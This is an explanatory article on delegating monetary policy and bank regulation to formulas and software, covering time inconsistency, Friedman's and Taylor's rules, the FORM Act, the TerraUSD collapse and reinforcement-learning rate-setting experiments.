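# Algorithms in monetary policy and financial regulation, and oversight of a financial system no human understands

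## How interest rates and bank rules are decided, and what it means to delegate them to an algorithm

Algorithmic monetary policy is the use of a formula or computer program to set a central bank's interest rate, which committees of officials decide today. Algorithmic financial regulation is the use of such tools by the public authorities that check whether banks and markets are safe. Economists have argued for fixed monetary rules since the 1930s. The best known today is the Taylor rule, which calculates the interest rate from inflation and the state of the economy. Regulators already let large banks use their own statistical models to work out how much capital they must hold, and programs do much of the trading on financial markets.

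Machine learning, in which software derives its rules from data, has led people to propose delegating more kinds of decisions to algorithms and has raised a new concern about oversight. At the Jackson Hole conference of central bankers in August 2026, the Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier described a future in which AI agents can predict people but people cannot predict the agents. He calls this asymmetric understanding in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026).

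### The policy rate and the people who set it

A central bank's main instrument is the policy rate, a short-term interest rate that it steers to influence inflation and employment. In the United States this is the federal funds rate, which banks charge one another for overnight loans of the balances they keep at the country's central bank, the Federal Reserve (the Fed). The St. Louis Fed's *How Does the Fed Use Its Monetary Policy Tools* (2022) notes that the borrowing and lending banks determine this rate, not the Fed. The Fed steers it by setting the interest rate it pays on those balances. A bank that can earn 4 percent by leaving money at the Fed has no reason to lend it to another bank at 3 percent, so when the Fed changes the rate it pays, the federal funds rate follows.

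The change then affects the rates at which households and firms borrow. According to the Federal Reserve's public explainer, *Monetary Policy*, rates on short-term loans, floating-rate mortgages and many credit lines respond quickly. Rates on longer loans depend on where lenders expect the policy rate to go over the life of the loan, so the Fed can also influence them through statements about future policy. By late 2008 the Fed had cut its target from 5.25 percent to near zero. With almost no room left to cut, it announced that it would probably keep policy loose until the labour market had improved markedly, and long-term bond yields fell. Whoever delegates the policy rate to a program must therefore also decide who will make statements about future policy.

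The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets the target for interest rates, usually at eight meetings a year. Twelve people vote: the seven governors of the Federal Reserve Board, the president of the New York Fed, and four of the other eleven regional presidents in rotation. Congress has given them a mandate to pursue maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates, but it attached no numbers to these goals. The committee defined stable prices as inflation of 2 percent a year. It has set no figure for employment because the highest sustainable level changes over time and may not be directly measurable.

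Two Federal Reserve decisions in autumn 2026 illustrate how much judgement the mandate leaves to the committee. The *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) for September record a long staff briefing on bond yields, oil prices, the dollar and surveys of what investors expected, after which the committee voted 12–0 to raise its target. Six weeks later, with inflation still elevated, it voted 10–2 to stay at 3.75 to 4 percent. The two dissenters, Lisa Cook and Beth Hammack, had the same mandate as the other ten members but wanted a quarter-point rise, as reported in EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Holds Target Range at 3.75% to 4% in 10-2 Vote* (2026).

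Bank supervisors examine banks' accounts and risks, enforce the rules and order weak banks to make changes. Above all, they watch a bank's capital, the owners' stake, which absorbs losses first. A bank with $100 of loans and $5 of capital can lose $5 before its depositors and other lenders are in danger. If capital falls too low, the authorities can close the bank. In the United States, the Fed both sets interest rates and supervises banks, though it shares supervision with other bodies.

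### Why legislatures hand these decisions to experts

Voters do not elect the people who make these decisions. The main economic argument for that arrangement comes from *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977), which shows that even a competent and honest government can have trouble keeping to its best plan. In the paper's example, a government wants no houses on a flood plain and announces that it will build no dams there. If people believed this, they would live elsewhere. But they can work out that once houses stand on the plain, protecting them will be the government's best policy, so they build, and the government pays for the dams. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the best plan today stops being the best choice when the time comes to carry it out.

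Inflation follows the same logic. Suppose unemployment *u* obeys

u = uₙ − α(π − πᵉ)

Here uₙ is the rate to which unemployment naturally returns, π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they agreed their wages, and α is the strength of the effect. Unexpected inflation makes labour cheaper than the two sides had bargained for, and firms hire more. Now give the policymaker a loss function, a formula that scores how far the economy is from its goals. The standard one, which appears in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), amounts to

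½(u − kuₙ)² + ½γπ²

The policymaker wants unemployment a little below its natural rate (k is less than 1) and dislikes inflation with weight γ. Once wages are fixed, the loss is smallest where γπ = α(u − kuₙ), which means some inflation. Workers foresee this and build it into their wages. The surprise disappears, unemployment stays at uₙ, and what remains is

π = α(1 − k)uₙ / γ

With a natural unemployment rate of 5 percent, k = 0.8, α = 0.5 and γ = 0.25, inflation runs at 2 percent a year without lowering unemployment. If the policymaker could credibly promise zero inflation, unemployment would still be 5 percent.

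Kydland and Prescott's solution was rules that were "simple and easily understood", so that the public would notice any departure. They suggested that Congress might legislate the rules with a two-year delay before they took effect. But rules this simple work badly when something unforeseen happens. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, instead proposed appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation than society does, which means a higher γ in the formula. Employment then swings more after a large supply shock, such as a jump in oil prices, so Rogoff concluded that the ideal weight on inflation is large but finite. From the early 1990s, legislatures leaned towards independent experts. Reforms in New Zealand, Sweden and the United Kingdom drew heavily on this research, as did discussion of the design of the European Central Bank.

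American law now protects the Fed's independence more strongly than that of most agencies. On June 29, 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the president may dismiss the heads of agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission at will, but it let Fed governor Lisa Cook stay in her post while she contested her dismissal. According to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence*, a governor can be removed only for a cause that implies unfitness for the post, and wanting a more congenial replacement is not such a cause. The Court relied on a historical tradition of keeping monetary policy out of politics. Jones Day (2026) notes that it remains unclear how far the Fed may exercise executive power under the same protection. The Fed's independence may therefore be harder to defend in bank supervision than in monetary policy.

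Bank supervisors can find it hard to carry out their threats, as Buol and Vaughan (2003) point out in *Rules vs. Discretion*. A supervisor can threaten to close any bank whose capital falls below 5 percent of its assets, but when a bank reaches that point, closing it is expensive and the supervisor is tempted to wait. Bankers who expect leniency let their capital fall. Congress responded in 1991 with a law that requires supervisors to act once capital drops below set thresholds and leaves them discretion above those thresholds. Part of bank supervision therefore already follows a mechanical rule that any banker can read.

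The 1977 argument only partly supports using an algorithm to combine the two cures, although an algorithm could hold to a rule far more detailed than a legislature would write. A program that recalculates the best rate at every meeting, using the loss function above, would produce the same useless 2 percent inflation as a person who did the same, because choosing the best action afresh each time is the method Kydland and Prescott attacked. To avoid this, the program has to stick to a rule that the public believes it will keep, and people find it hard to check a rule they cannot read.

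### Three grades of delegation

Delegation means giving a decision to another person, body or machine, with or without the power to take it back. Software can receive a decision in three grades:

1. It advises. A model forecasts inflation or proposes a rate, and the committee votes as before.
2. It decides unless a human overrides it. The program's rate takes effect on Thursday unless the committee meets on Wednesday and sets it aside.
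3. It decides alone. People can change the result only by changing the program, or the law that put it in charge.

Mustacchi (2026), in *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?*, argues that an AI system can shape a decision without the authority to make it, because it influences which trends and risks officials consider. In her view, human oversight is meaningful only if the people involved can understand the output, question it and, where necessary, reject it.

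Overseers also differ in how much time they have. The FOMC usually has several weeks between meetings to question a proposed rate, while a person watching a trading program may have less than a second. Blame probably matters too, because an official who wrongly overrules the program is blamed alone, while one who follows it into a mistake shares the blame with others. A formal power to override can go unused for years.

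### Three reasons why a decision can be opaque

Secrecy is the simplest reason outsiders don't understand an algorithm. A trading firm knows how its program works but prefers not to tell. An inspector with legal powers can make the firm explain it.

Even when every clause of a bond contract is public, hardly anyone will understand all of it if it runs to hundreds of pages and its payments depend on thousands of separate loans. More staff, more time or better software can help, but investors and supervisors may decline to pay for them.

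The hardest kind arises when software has learned its rule from data and nobody, including its builders, can explain that rule in human terms. As Brunnermeier describes it, engineers can record everything that goes into a neural network, happens inside it and comes out, but with current methods they often cannot turn that record into a faithful causal explanation of a complex decision. When such a system rejects a loan application, analysts can estimate which inputs mattered most, or what change would have reversed the result, without finding the mechanism that produced it. If people ask the system for its reasons, the answer is another output that they have to test. Such systems lack explainability, which is the degree to which people can get a true account of why a system produced a given decision. Explainability matters especially where the law requires an authority to give reasons.

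A program can be opaque in all of these ways at once. If a trading firm published every parameter of its neural network, the network would no longer be secret, but most readers still would not understand it. Brunnermeier adds that this kind of opacity does not relieve organisations of responsibility for the systems they build or use.

### When the past stops being a guide

Any algorithm for setting interest rates or bank rules draws on past data, whether its designers fitted a formula to the data or the software learned from it directly. Two warnings from the 1970s apply to such algorithms.

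In what is now called the Lucas critique, the American economist Robert Lucas pointed out that relationships in past data can break down when policy changes, because people change their behaviour in response. The usual example is the Phillips curve, the pattern of high inflation going together with low unemployment. It looked stable enough for governments to use, but in the 1970s many countries had high inflation and high unemployment at the same time.

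Kydland and Prescott simulated what happens when a government sets policy without allowing for how firms will adapt to it. The government adjusts a tax credit to steady business investment. Economists estimate how firms invest, the government computes the best policy from that estimate, firms adapt, and the cycle repeats. In one run, the first two rounds improved the economy's performance, but it deteriorated after the third and settled at a level clearly worse than if the government had left the credit alone. In another run, each round produced wider swings than the last. These are stylised examples with parameters that Kydland and Prescott chose, so they show that the loop can go wrong but give little evidence of how often it does. Software that learns from decades of human rate-setting, takes over, and then retrains on the results would run a similar loop.

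Goodhart's law, which the British economist Charles Goodhart formulated in 1975, holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. Steele (1999), in *What Is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the regularity may have been real but depended on the institutions in place when people gathered the data. Suppose a lender notices that customers who use less than a third of their credit limit rarely default, and makes this the test for a loan. Applicants learn of the test and move their debts elsewhere for a month, so the share of credit used soon predicts very little about who will default.

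A program that sets interest rates would face this problem from the start, because the mandate doesn't include the numbers that a loss function needs. The unemployment rate is the obvious measure of "maximum employment", but it excludes people who have given up looking for work, so a program scored on it alone would count their giving up as an improvement. The FOMC also looks at discouraged and underemployed workers. Someone would have to decide how much weight to give each group. They would also have to choose γ, which is a political choice about how much unemployment to accept for lower inflation.

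### Four questions for every case

The same four questions apply to a formula, a bank's risk model or a trading program, and the FOMC's answers provide a standard for comparison.

1. What did people delegate, and in which grade? Congress delegated the choice of the policy rate and much of the interpretation of the goals, and it kept the power to write the mandate.
2. Who could understand the decisions? Outsiders can read the committee's statements, minutes and votes, and can argue with them in ordinary economic terms, even if nobody can see into twelve heads.
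3. Who could override them? Congress can change the law. The president cannot dismiss a governor for voting the wrong way on rates.
4. Who answered for the result? Named officials explain themselves in public and before Congress. They face no formal repercussions when the Fed misses its goals, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) observes, so even with people in charge, answering for a decision has mostly meant having to defend it.

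## Fixed formulas for money and interest rates

### Friedman's rule and the computer

In 1984 the economist Milton Friedman told members of Congress that he had spent decades going about monetary reform the wrong way, by looking for a good rule and then trying to persuade the Federal Reserve to adopt it. His rule was to make the quantity of money grow at the same rate every year, whatever the economy was doing. Friedman (1984), in *Monetary Policy Structures*, gave the rate as 3 percent a year. In the recording *Tape 64*, he accepted any steady rate from 3 to 5 percent.

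Friedman claimed that if the Fed had taken this advice twenty years earlier, the country would have avoided the inflation of those years and the Fed would have been a modest accounting office without much prestige. More people would then have thought that "you might as well replace it with a computer". Friedman thought central bankers had rejected the rule because it would have made them less important, and that they had easily persuaded themselves it was bad for the country. By 1984 he wanted to go further and permanently freeze the stock of currency and bank reserves, which would leave a central bank with nothing to decide. The writer Sebastian Mallaby revived the idea in 2026 in a proposal for an algorithmic Federal Reserve.

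Friedman also found it intolerable that unelected officials could cause a major inflation or recession. He would rather have put the Fed under the Treasury or Congress, expecting more small mistakes but fewer disasters. He had already seen the Fed evade a target. In 1975 Congress made it announce its goals for money growth a year ahead. When the money supply overshot the target, the Fed started the next year's target from the higher level, a practice called base drift. It also kept several definitions of money so that it could switch between them.

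Friedman wanted Congress to ask the Fed to target a single number, the monetary base, which consists of currency and banks' balances at the Fed. He admitted that M1, which counts the public's cash and checking deposits, was more closely related to business activity. But the Fed controls the base completely, so Congress could audit the target and the Fed would have no excuse for missing it.

### How velocity broke the rule

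The case for steady money growth starts from an identity:

MV = PY

M is the quantity of money, P the price level and Y the quantity of goods and services the economy produces. V is velocity, the number of times a year that the average dollar pays for some of that output. The equation is always true, because economists calculate V from the other three. In growth rates it becomes

money growth + velocity growth = inflation + output growth

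If output grows by 3 percent a year and velocity is constant, 3 percent money growth keeps prices stable. A rule can also allow for velocity that rises or falls predictably, as when Friedman estimated that the velocity of M1 had risen by about 3 percent a year for thirty years.

The trend broke in the early 1980s. Regulators had begun to let banks pay interest on checking accounts, and people moved savings into them. Those dollars counted as M1 but changed hands slowly. Friedman himself estimated that the new accounts had lowered velocity by about 11 percent. If a computer holds money growth at 3 percent in a year when velocity falls by 5 percent, total spending has to shrink by 2 percent. Wages and prices are slow to fall, so firms cut output and jobs instead, while the computer keeps money growth at 3 percent.

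Friedman knew about the problem and tried to correct for it by subtracting 8 percent from the money figures before putting them into his forecasting equations. He predicted that inflation would reach 6 to 8 percent by the end of 1984, and about 10 percent in 1985 if money kept growing at 7 percent a year. Consumer prices rose by about 4 percent in each of those years. In 1987 the Fed stopped setting a target for M1.

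Friedman's supporters can reply that velocity depends partly on policy. People hold more money when inflation and interest rates fall, and both might have swung less under a steady rule. This argument applies the Lucas critique in defence of the rule, and it has some force. But it does not address the new bank accounts, which came from a change in the law, because a fixed growth rate does not adjust for such changes.

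### The Taylor rule

Economists then looked for rules that respond to the economy and that set an interest rate instead of a quantity of money. Taylor (1993), in *Discretion versus policy rules in practice*, drew on a project that had compared such rules in nine models of the world economy. Rules that steered by the money supply or the exchange rate did worse at steadying output and prices than rules that responded to output and prices directly. The models disagreed about the exact numbers, so the Stanford economist John Taylor picked round ones:

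rate = inflation + 0.5 × output gap + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 2

The output gap is the percentage by which the economy's output is above or below what it could produce without raising inflation. The final 2 is the real interest rate (the rate minus inflation) that Taylor assumed for an economy in balance. When inflation is at its 2 percent target and the output gap is zero, the rule gives a policy rate of 4 percent.

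Inflation appears twice in the formula, so each extra point of inflation raises the rate by a point and a half. The rate rises by more than inflation because borrowers care about the interest rate after inflation. If inflation rose by one point and the central bank raised its rate by only half a point, borrowing would become cheaper in real terms, and people would borrow and spend more when the bank wanted them to spend less.

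With inflation at 4 percent and output 1 percent above potential, the sum is 4 + 0.5 + 1 + 2, or 7.5 percent.

Taylor found that this formula closely matched what the Fed had done between 1987 and 1992, although nobody at the Fed had been using it. The largest gap came in 1987, when the Fed cut interest rates after the stock market crashed.

Taylor proposed his formula only as a guide for policymakers. Unlike Friedman, he thought that operating a rule "requires judgment and cannot be done by computer". Someone has to decide whether a rise in prices is temporary, which may mean looking at wages, futures markets and surveys. They also have to predict productivity and the size of the labour force to estimate potential output. After a shock like the 1987 crash, the Fed needs more than a simple rule.

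### What officials knew at the time

Nobody can observe potential output, and statisticians keep revising their figures for actual output for years. In the earlier example, the committee sees inflation of 4 percent and an output gap of +1 percent, and sets a rate of 7.5 percent. Two years later, better data show that output had been 2 percent below potential. With that gap, the rule gives 4 − 1 + 1 + 2, or 6 percent. The committee followed the rule exactly, but its rate was 1.5 points higher than the rule gives with the corrected data.

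Errors in the 1970s were far larger and ran the other way. Using revised data, Taylor had found that the Fed kept rates well below his rule in that decade, which suggested that the rule would have prevented the Great Inflation. Athanasios Orphanides, then an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, repeated the exercise in *Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation* (2000), using only the data the government had published by each quarter. He found that the official output gap was too pessimistic by about two percentage points in 1969 and by more than ten in 1975. Because the rule puts a weight of one half on the gap, these errors would have lowered the rate it gave by about 1 point in 1969 and more than 5 in 1975. With the data available at the time, the rule gave rates close to those the Fed actually set.

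The mistake behind these numbers was reasonable. Output had grown by 4.2 percent a year from 1950 to 1969, and government economists assumed that potential output would keep growing at 4 percent or slightly more. But productivity growth had already slowed. Output grew by an average of only 2.8 percent a year from 1970 to 1998, and the official estimate of potential growth didn't come down to 3 percent until 1979. Economists also believed that unemployment could safely fall to 4 percent, but later estimates put the safe level for that time at about 6 percent. After each recession they saw a great deal of slack in the economy, and the formula would have given results consistent with that view.

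*Taylor Rules and the Great Inflation* (Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy and Papell, 2009) points out that if the Fed of the 1970s was in effect following a Taylor rule with the data it had, then the rule produced the Great Inflation and is a doubtful guide for later policy. But the official estimate of the output gap was not the only one available, and the paper turns to what economists published about full employment during the decade. Someone would have had to choose an estimate for a program that applied the rule, and in 1975 that choice could matter more than the formula.

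Smaller errors cause trouble in calm years too. In *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data*, Orphanides (1997) recalculated the rule's interest rates for 1987 to 1992, when the rule had seemed to fit so well, using forecasts that Fed staff had prepared at the time. The results differed from those based on revised data by as much as nearly 2 percentage points. Most of the fit disappeared, and predicting each quarter that the Fed would leave its rate unchanged would have been more accurate than using the rule.

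Orphanides also found that people had misread the Fed's policy in 1992 because they relied on revised data. In those data, the Fed appeared to have kept its rate below the rule, and commentators explained that it was helping an economy short of credit. With the data available at the time, the Fed's rate was above the rule all year, so it had not made the decision they were explaining. Anyone who wants to hold officials to a formula has to keep a record of the data those officials had at the time.

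### Does policy work better near a rule?

The best evidence for rules comes from comparisons across countries. *Historical Performance of Rule Like Monetary Policy* (2023) covers nine countries and, following Orphanides's warning, uses the data that policymakers had at the time. Periods when policy was closer to a rule were more stable, mainly because inflation was steadier. The timing of the policy shifts, and tests of whether one series helps to predict the other, suggest that the policy caused the stability. But such tests can't rule out a common cause. For example, a government that becomes serious about inflation may appoint stricter central bankers and also rein in its own budget.

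Svensson (2002), in *What Is Wrong with Taylor Rules?*, argues that a central bank using all its information to pursue stable prices and output will often set rates close to a Taylor-type formula, because inflation and the output gap are usually the most important things to know. On this view, the closeness is a by-product of good policy. He adds that even the best-fitting formulas leave a third or more of the variation in the Fed's rate changes unexplained. The Fed also did not follow the original rule closely in its most successful decades, the calm 1980s and 1990s. Yellen (2015), writing to Congress as Fed chair, pointed out that the actual rate often diverged substantially from the rule, and that policy was tighter than the rule for much of that time.

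The evidence supports predictable policy that reacts firmly to inflation, but it is much less informative about whether a central bank should strictly follow any particular formula.

### What a formula leaves out

Svensson's main objection is that a formula with two inputs leaves out most of what a central bank knows. Changes in interest rates take a year or more to affect prices, so officials need to act on whatever will affect future inflation. When a stock market crashes or a financial crisis breaks out in Asia, they can judge the likely damage within days. A Taylor rule responds only once the damage shows up in the figures for output and prices. For a small country that trades a lot, the formula leaves out even more, notably the exchange rate, foreign demand and foreign interest rates.

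A central bank could revise its formula after every surprise. Svensson imagines a bank that publishes its rule in a special report, promises to follow it, and leaves monetary policy to "a clerk with a hand calculator" until the next revision. The promise means little if the bank revises the rule often. The bank could instead write every foreseeable event into the rule, but then the rule would no longer be simple and outsiders couldn't check that the bank was following it. Svensson also objects to Taylor's own proposal to treat the formula as a guideline, because the public then can't tell when a departure is justified.

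Cochrane, Taylor and Wieland reply that economists do not know which model is right, and that a policy tuned to one model can do badly in another. They accept that in any given model the best policy responds to every variable and every shock, but they prefer a simple rule that comes reasonably close to the best result in many models. They also doubt that a real central bank could carry out the complicated alternative. Svensson grants that variants of the Taylor rule have performed well in such comparisons, though he notes that the models were rather similar and mostly described closed economies.

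Both sides were arguing about formulas short enough for a person to write down. Software that learns its own rule can take in many more variables, so later experiments test whether it can beat the Taylor rule. Blunt rules may also be useful, since Brunnermeier considers them as a defence against AI traders that try to outguess the authorities.

*What Rule for the Federal Reserve?* (Svensson, 2020) recommends forecast targeting instead of a fixed formula. Officials choose a path for the policy rate over the coming years, publish the inflation and unemployment they expect from it, and show that other paths would miss the mandate by more. Svensson says the bank's response to news is too complex to write as a formula, but outsiders can still judge whether the forecasts were sensible and whether the results came near the goals. The central banks of New Zealand, Norway and Sweden have published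 such paths for years, and Svensson knows of no trouble with markets mistaking them for promises. He could find no central bank that had committed itself to a Taylor-type rule.

### Congress tries to write the rule into law

House Republicans wanted the Fed to measure its interest rate decisions against a fixed formula. The *Fed Oversight Reform and Modernization Act of 2015*, or FORM Act, would have required the chair to send Congress a formula within 48 hours of every FOMC meeting, with its coefficients and the names of the members who had voted for it. The bill set out Taylor's 1993 equation in words as the "Reference Policy Rule". If the committee's formula differed from it, the chair had to explain how far and why. The office of the bill's sponsor, Representative Bill Huizenga, argued in *H.R. 3189, the Fed Oversight Reform and Modernization FORM Act of 2015* that an equation would show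 exactly why the Fed had made a decision and let the public predict the next one.

The bill would have put the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, in charge of enforcement. Whenever the formula changed materially, the GAO would have had seven days to report whether the Fed was complying with the law. If the Fed was not complying, a congressional committee could have summoned the chair to testify and then ordered an audit of monetary policy. The bill called for the most accurate data, "subject to all historical revisions", but most revisions arrive long after seven days.

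The bill would have left policy decisions to the FOMC. The committee could have abandoned its plans whenever it judged that "changing market conditions" made them unachievable or unwise, as long as it sent Congress an explanation and a new formula within 48 hours.

Yellen objected that the bill would put Congress and the GAO in a position to second-guess each decision as the committee was making it. Since the late 1970s, she wrote, Congress had set the goals and left the Fed to choose the means. She expected the bill to lead to political pressure, greater fears of inflation and higher market interest rates.

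Yellen's other argument concerned interest rates near zero. With inflation at 1 percent and output 6 percent below potential, the Taylor rule gives 1 − 3 − 0.5 + 2, or −0.5 percent. After 2008, when its rate was near zero, the Fed relied on bond purchases and statements about future policy, neither of which appears in the formula. Yellen cited a study by Fed economists which suggested that under the reference rule, unemployment would still have been above 6 percent in late 2015, compared with an actual rate of about 5 percent, and inflation would have been somewhat below zero. The estimate comes from a model and from staff of the institution the bill would have constrained, but the formula's problem near zero does not depend on it.

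The House passed the FORM Act on November 19, 2015 by 241 votes to 185. The White House opposed it as well. Labonte (2015), in *Federal Reserve*, a Congressional Research Service analysis, was milder than Yellen, judging that this and similar bills would "arguably somewhat reduce" the Fed's independence. According to LegiScan's *US HB3189* (2015), the FORM Act went to the Senate Banking Committee that December and advanced no further. In June 2017 the House passed the Financial CHOICE Act, a broad rollback of banking regulation, by 233 votes to 186. Svensson notes that it repeated the FORM Act's provisions on policy rules word for word. The Senate did not pass it either.

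The Fed has since done part of this voluntarily. Its staff were already regularly giving FOMC members the Taylor rule's rate by 2000, and the St. Louis Fed had published it every month since 1998. In July 2017, a month after the CHOICE vote, the Fed added a comparison of its actual rate with those given by several rules to its twice-yearly *Monetary Policy Report*. It has usually kept the comparison since, with a warning that such rules leave out much that matters. The Atlanta Fed's online calculator lets anyone change the inflation measure or the weights. Taylor welcomed the growing attention to rules that year in *Rules Versus Discretion* (2017). Because the rules' rates often differ by a percentage point or more, the Fed can nearly always point to one that is not far from its actual rate.

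### TerraUSD, a formula that ran by itself

No central bank has handed its decisions to a formula, so the closest real-world test comes from private money. TerraUSD, which Terraform Labs launched in 2020, was a stablecoin, a digital token designed to keep a price of one dollar. The issuers of most stablecoins maintain the price by holding dollars or government bonds that they can pay out. TerraUSD instead relied on a program and a second token, Luna, whose price could move freely.

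The program let anyone, at any time, exchange one TerraUSD for a dollar's worth of newly created Luna, or a dollar's worth of Luna for one TerraUSD. It destroyed whatever it took in. If TerraUSD slipped to 98 cents, a trader could buy one, exchange it for a dollar's worth of Luna, sell the Luna and keep two cents. Traders doing this would buy up TerraUSD and shrink its supply until the price returned to a dollar.

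This worked only if people wanted to buy the Luna. Cashing in a billion TerraUSD creates 12.5 million Luna when Luna trades at $80, a billion when it trades at $1, and a hundred billion when it trades at one cent. The new tokens lower the price, so cashing in the same amount of TerraUSD again creates even more Luna. Holders who expect this have a strong reason to sell before others do.

In early May 2022, about 18 billion TerraUSD were in circulation. Most were deposited in Anchor, a lending program that paid depositors nearly 20 percent a year, a rate its borrowers' payments could not cover. On May 7 large holders began to withdraw and sell, and TerraUSD's price dipped just below a dollar. By May 9 it had fallen below 70 cents, and on May 11 it fell as low as about 30 cents. Luna had traded near $80 a few days earlier. By May 13 it was worth a tiny fraction of a cent, and the number of Luna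 tokens had grown from roughly 350 million to about 6.5 trillion. Together, TerraUSD and Luna had lost some $40 billion in value.

People intervened, but late and with poor options. A foundation linked to Terraform had collected more than 80,000 bitcoin, worth nearly $3 billion, as an emergency reserve. It spent almost all of it from May 8 onwards without restoring TerraUSD's price. The program also had a brake that gave people worse terms when too many cashed in at once, which slowed the creation of Luna but left TerraUSD holders stuck. On May 11 Do Kwon, Terraform's co-founder, backed a plan to loosen the brake and raise the daily capacity from about $290 million to $1.2 billion. This would let more holders out by flooding the market with Luna faster. On May 12, when there was little left to save, the operators of the computers that ran the system halted it, restarted it, and soon halted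 it again.

TerraUSD's program had the commitment that Kydland and Prescott had found lacking in governments, and it kept making the promised exchanges even though each one made matters worse. The code was public, and a careful reader could have worked out the spiral in advance. Iron, a coin with a similar weakness, had collapsed in much the same way in June 2021. Being able to read the formula did not make TerraUSD safe, and openness may even have sped up the run, because holders could watch one another's withdrawals on a public ledger.

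In May 2021 TerraUSD had fallen to about 92 cents and recovered after a trading firm, following talks with Kwon, secretly bought large amounts of the coin. Terraform presented the recovery as proof that the formula worked, so investors who had checked both the program and its record were misled by the record. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described the purchases to a New York jury, which found Kwon and the company liable for fraud in April 2024. Kwon pleaded guilty to criminal fraud charges in August 2025, and that December a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

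## Experiments in which software sets the interest rate

Taylor chose the round numbers in his formula. Since about 2021, researchers have been letting software find the numbers instead, though only in simulations. Some of these programs learn by trial and error to steer a simulated economy. More recently, researchers have used large language models to simulate FOMC members debating and voting.

### Learning a rule by trial and error

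Reinforcement learning means training software by trial and error to choose the actions that bring the highest long-run reward. Wang, Feinstein and Chen (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Monetary Policy Under Macroeconomic Uncertainty*, applied it to the Fed's problem. Each quarter their software observes the state of the economy, which consists of inflation, unemployment, the output gap and the current policy rate. It then takes an action: it cuts the rate by half a percentage point, raises it by half a point or leaves it alone. At the end of the quarter it receives a reward:

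reward = −[(inflation − 2)² + 0.5 × (unemployment − 4.5)² + 0.1 × (rate change)²]

The reward is the negative of a loss function, and the researchers admit that the function's weights are somewhat arbitrary. The reward is −4 when inflation is 4 percent, unemployment is 4.5 percent and the interest rate does not change.

The software steers a simulated economy, a set of equations in which next quarter's inflation, unemployment and output gap depend on this quarter's values, the policy rate and random shocks. Wang and colleagues estimated the strength of each link from American data for 1955 to 2025. A practice run lasts up to 80 quarters, or twenty years.

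One of the simplest methods they tried is Q-learning, in which the software keeps a table with a row for every state and a column for every action. Inflation of 3.9 percent and 4.0 percent would otherwise need separate rows, so the researchers sorted each variable into six or seven bands, which gives 6 × 6 × 7 × 6 = 1,512 rows. Each entry is an estimate of the total future reward if the software takes that action now and the best available actions afterwards. A discount factor makes later rewards count for less. At 0.95, a reward next quarter counts for 95 percent of the same reward today.

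After every quarter the software corrects one entry. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, gives the correction in a form equivalent to this:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward + discount factor × best next value − old value)

Suppose the table's entry for holding the interest rate in some state is −10. The software holds, receives a reward of −4 and moves to a state whose highest entry is −8. With a discount factor of 0.95, the new estimate for holding is −4 + 0.95 × (−8) = −11.6, which is lower than the current entry. A learning rate of 0.1 moves the entry a tenth of the way to that estimate, to −10.16. If holding keeps turning out badly in the original state, its entry will eventually fall below the entry for raising the rate, and the software will start to raise it instead.

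The software has to try the other actions to learn what they do. Wang and colleagues had it choose an action at random a tenth of the time, which no central bank could do with a real economy. It also needs far more data than the historical record contains. One variant trained for 10,000 runs, or up to 200,000 simulated years, in a model economy that the researchers had estimated from seventy years of real data.

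The finished policy is easy to inspect. Anyone can print the table, look up a row and see which action has the highest number. A reader who found the software cutting rates at 8 percent inflation would know something was wrong. But the table contains no economic explanation of its numbers. Other methods replace the table with a neural network, which makes even this kind of inspection difficult.

### Did the software beat the Taylor rule?

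Wang and colleagues tried nine learning methods and scored them over 100 to 200 simulated runs. The plain Q-learning table did best, with an average score of −615 and a standard deviation of 310. The best neural network scored −681 ± 438, and the Taylor rule scored −683 ± 502. Never changing the rate scored −715 ± 409. Their main results cover six of the nine methods, and four of those six did worse than the Taylor rule.

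Taking the square root of each average loss converts it to percentage points. By this measure, inflation was typically 2.9 points away from its target under Q-learning and 3.1 points away under the Taylor rule. Unemployment was about 2.3 points away under both.

Q-learning's average score is 68 points higher than the Taylor rule's, but single runs vary by several hundred points. If each method had 100 independent runs, the gap is only 1.1 times its standard error, and with 200 runs it is 1.6 times. Researchers usually want a ratio of about 2 before they rule out chance. Picking the best of nine methods after seeing the scores also makes the winner look better than it is. The lower spread of the Q-learning scores is probably a more solid result than the higher average, because it suggests that the learned policy had fewer disastrous runs.

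Wang and colleagues compared their software with two versions of the Taylor rule and with doing nothing, but left out an important benchmark, the best policy calculated directly. It is therefore hard to say how close −615 comes to the best possible score. Engineers can calculate such a policy when an economy follows linear equations and the loss is a sum of squares, using a method that long predates modern machine learning. Rawat reports that where such exact methods are available, they generally match or beat learning.

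Leaving the interest rate unchanged for twenty years scored almost as well as the Taylor rule, which suggests that the rate has little effect on this simulated economy. One likely reason is that the Fed tends to raise its rate when it expects inflation, so high rates and high inflation often appear together in the data. Equations that leave out what the Fed was reacting to will understate how much a higher rate reduces inflation.

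### Simulated people who react as they did to the Fed

Hinterlang and Tänzer believed their 2021 paper, *Optimal monetary policy using reinforcement learning*, was the first to use that method to look for the best monetary policy. They modeled the American economy using data from 1987 to 2007, once with linear equations and once with a neural network, and had software learn to set the interest rate in each model. In the neural network model, the linear rules the software learned cut the central bank's loss by over 35 percent, and more flexible rules cut it by over 43 percent. Both kinds of rule did better than the rates the Fed had actually set.

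These gains are much larger than those Wang and colleagues found, but the test favored the rules. The data cover only 80 quarters, with no deep recession and no period of rates near zero. The researchers scored the rules by replaying the same years they had used to estimate their equations for the economy, and officials at the time did not have those equations.

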